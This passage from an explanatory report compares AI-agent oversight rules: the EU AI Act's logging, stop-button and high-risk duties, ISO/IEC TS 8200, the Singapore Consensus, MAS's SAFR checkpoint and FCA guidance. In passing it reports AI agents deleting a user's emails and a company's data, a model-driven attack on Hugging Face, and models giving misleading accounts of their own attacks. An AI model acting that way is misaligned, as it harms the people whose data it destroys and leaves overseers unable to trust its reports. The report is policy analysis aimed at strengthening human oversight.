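METR was able to study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to supply the transcripts. A legal duty to keep records and show them to investigators would not depend on a company's consent. The EU AI Act of 2024 contains such duties and also requires systems to be understandable and stoppable. These duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the first start in December 2027. Most other official texts on agents are voluntary or still in draft.

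### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 6 defines two main categories of high-risk AI. One covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices.

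The classification depends on what a system is for and takes little account of how much damage its permissions allow. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that writes code or tidies an inbox usually isn't, even if it can delete a company's database. As far as the published accounts show, the agents that deleted Summer Yue's emails and PocketOS's data were not doing anything listed in Annex III, so these duties would not have covered them.

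An agent with an Annex III use can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts job applications by file type. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them. Ranking applicants would normally count as profiling.

A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general office agent to rank applicants has changed the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including building in logging and human oversight. It may not be able to meet these duties, because it doesn't control the agent's harness or model.

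The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes. An employer using an AI recruitment agent in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before the high-risk duties begin, although data protection and employment law already apply.

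### What the Act requires

Five articles of the 2024 Act contain most of the duties on operation and records.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions on the system's abilities, limits and oversight measures and, where relevant, on collecting and interpreting its logs |
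| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent overseers with the authority to act, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, with the same exception |

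Article 14 comes closest to the questions pilots ask about their automation. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state requirement matters when an operator stops an agent halfway through a job.

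The article requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't mention modes. A provider could meet it with a clear mode display and a preview of the next action, but could also argue that something else is enough. Article 13 doesn't fill this gap, because the instructions it requires for deployers describe how the system works in general, not what it is doing now.

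Article 12 also defines what to record only in broad terms. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, in use and after sale. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to include the permission mode, the approval for each action or the delegation chain. It also doesn't explicitly require the log to be tamper-evident.

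Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident that had occurred in its own tests the previous January. Those tests did not involve high-risk systems under the Act, but the delay shows that a company could lawfully delete its logs before anyone had a reason to look at them.

Another weakness is that each company has to keep only the logs under its control. An employer that rents an agent over the internet may hold a list of assigned tasks while the provider holds the log of tool calls, so an investigator would need both.

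Article 21 requires providers to give authorities access to the logs they control after a reasoned request. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. OpenAI's deactivation of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack shows why such a rule is useful, though the Act might not have applied to it. Both articles serve public authorities and give no similar access to a rejected applicant or an independent research group.

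### Standards for control and logging

Technical standards can turn general duties into something an engineer can test. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. They use technical specifications for subjects that are still developing.

Controllability here means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how the system works. The specification covers how a controller can observe the system's state and changes to it, how control is transferred, what resources this takes, and how to handle uncertainty during a transfer. It also covers ways to check that all this works.

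When an operator stops an AI agent that has updated half of a customer list, they have to find out which half before they can finish the job or reverse it. A stop button would therefore halt the agent quickly, but the operator would still need time to take over. A list of completed and unfinished steps would shorten that time.

ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, when European standards bodies were preparing to adopt it in support of the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but many will probably follow a standard because it is easier. If the EU recognises the logging standard, its list of events could matter more in practice than the broad wording of Article 12.

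The lack of such standards also helps explain the later dates. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it pointed out that companies did not yet have the standards they needed to comply.

### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes. In its companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten voluntary principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the third, auditability, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

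The report divides the work of achieving this among three groups:

- Developers build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also build a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs, and use alerts based on them to respond to incidents.
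- Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

The last role is a useful addition because it doesn't clearly match the AI Act's provider or deployer categories. But it won't always belong to a single company. When a company's agent hands work to a contractor's agent, both firms may be coordinating part of the work, and they would still have to specify in their contract who combines the records.

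Logging an agent's reasoning is also less straightforward than logging its tool calls. Anthropic was misled by what its models wrote about their own attacks, so a record should label reasoning as the model's text and keep it separate from facts the harness recorded.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. Their examples best support the convergence on automatic logs. Chinese guidance calls for operational logs of system and user activity, and Article 12 calls for automatic logs, but the wording they quote from both does not mention protection against tampering.

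### Financial regulators in Singapore and the UK

Some of the most specific official work on AI agents is in finance, partly because an agent with access to an account can move money immediately. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with banks and technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that act by themselves, for example by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

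The SAFR framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), no action should go ahead until it has been declared, authorised and assessed. The framework covers what the agent may do, how the checkpoint assesses a proposed action, and what records the firm keeps for later review.

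Suppose a company allows its agent to pay existing suppliers up to S$5,000. If the agent proposes a payment of S$8,000, the checkpoint can hold it for a person to review, however the agent interprets its instructions. But a checkpoint that assesses each action separately might still allow two payments of S$4,000 to the same supplier, so it also needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

SAFR is a voluntary proposal, and Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that by October MAS had also helped to release open-source software that implements SAFR. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) announced separate draft guidelines that would carry more weight. They set out supervisory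 expectations for all financial institutions, covering human oversight, monitoring and AI agents, and MAS invited comments on them until 31 January 2026.

Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said in November that some customers give agents their bank login details, so the bank can't tell whether an agent is acting within its instructions. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol. The protocol would let the bank identify the agent and learn whom it represents, what authority it has, and where it came from. This would also improve the bank's records, in which an agent using a customer's password looks the same as the customer.

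In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 case studies and quotes the FCA as calling its good-practice examples "illustrative, non-exhaustive". The examples are guidance on binding rules, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers.

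National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight, with monitoring, trained staff and clear routes for raising problems. It found firms that had deployed AI tools before working out governance, which left nobody clearly accountable when risks appeared. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made them harder to audit.

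The FCA also wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Near-misses are especially useful for studying modes, because when an operator notices the wrong mode in time, there may be no damage and no other public record of the error. The regulator plans a further framework for agents in finance, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

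### Work at NIST

In July, Bengio and colleagues described work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that included no comparable set of duties for agents. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked the public for information on agent security and has worked on tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent.

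NIST was also planning reports that would adapt security controls to AI systems, including groups of agents. All of this work concerns security more than operability, and a secure agent can still confuse its operator. The MD-88's autopilot, for example, confused its captain even though no one had attacked it.

### Four duties compared

NIST's questions and plans, and the draft logging standard, can't yet be compared with the other texts duty by duty.

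| Text and status | Mode display | Ability to stop | Record content | Access for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | No explicit duty, but people must be able to monitor the system | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Authorities can request the provider's logs |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200: voluntary | Observable states and state changes | Intervention and transfer of control | Not its main subject | Creates no right of access |
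| Singapore Consensus: voluntary | Legibility is a principle | Interruptibility is a principle | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | For authorised parties, but creates no legal right |
| SAFR: voluntary | Focuses on what the agent may do | Checkpoint before each action | Records for review, accountability and putting errors right | Creates no right of access |
| FCA examples: guidance on binding rules | Monitoring by trained staff | Escalation routes and fallback options | Documentation of testing and approval | The FCA's existing powers over firms |

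The two texts backed by binding rules are the least specific about what an operator sees. Among UK texts, the Mills Review, the FCA's July study of AI in retail finance, comes closest to describing modes. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's "autonomy spectrum" of five human roles. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI compares options and makes recommendations, and eventually people mostly set boundaries and oversee results. A bank could use these roles to decide how much freedom to give an agent, but its staff would still need to see which role they were in at any moment.

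### Complying on paper

A company could have every feature in the EU row and still leave its staff unable to follow what the agent is doing. Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent in 2028. In `ask` mode, the agent needs approval for every email. Approving a shortlist switches the agent to `automatic` mode, a change explained on page 60 of the manual. A manager with the required training approves 20 of 400 applicants and expects to review the emails to the other 380 later, but the agent sends those rejections within two minutes.

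The agent has a stop button, but it sends the emails before the manager knows she needs to stop it. The log lists all 380 emails with their times, and the company will keep it for six months. It also records that she approved the shortlist, but not whether the screen showed her what else her approval would do. An auditor checking for a manual, a trained overseer, a stop button and a log would find all four.

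An authority could still decide that the provider had broken Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. A screen that hides a mode change from a trained manager arguably fails that requirement. The decision would depend on whether the authority checked that oversight features existed or examined what people could do with them.

Testing with trained users would show the difference. The provider could stop the agent at unexpected moments and ask managers which mode it was in, what it would do next and how to prevent that. Cockpit certification already requires showing that qualified crews can use the equipment. In a second test, the provider could give an auditor only the log and ask who authorised the rejections.

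In the FCA's examples, some firms assumed that people would understand what their AI produced, while one firm tested new complaint letters on a sample of consumers before using them. A firm could test an agent's approval screen on its own staff in the same way.

### Flexible and specific rules

The argument for flexible rules is that agents vary and change quickly. Claude Code's starting mode changed from manual approval to an AI reviewer while lawmakers were still working on delays to the AI Act. If a regulator had required a person to approve every action, it would have locked in a control that testers in Anthropic's study mostly failed to use well. Under the UK approach, the FCA also holds firms responsible for outcomes whichever model or vendor they use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

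Firms are less sure that existing rules are clear enough. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and payment companies, said it was unclear how current principles apply to agents, particularly on liability and definitions. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that its members want targeted clarity but disagree on how to get it. Some would welcome non-binding examples, while others want any clarification limited to clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

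Waiting also carries risks. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts before anyone had written a framework for the practice. Companies can't later recover an approval that nobody recorded, though they can correct a poor display in the next update.

Records suit specific rules. A regulator could require a record of the mode, approval, delegation chain and result for every irreversible action, much as aviation regulators list the parameters a flight recorder must capture. Limiting the requirement to irreversible actions would keep the burden low for small firms and for agents that only read or draft. Displays suit more flexible rules, because a coding tool and a payment agent may need different screens. The regulator could leave the design to the provider and require evidence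 that trained operators can identify the agent's mode, predict its next action and stop it in time.
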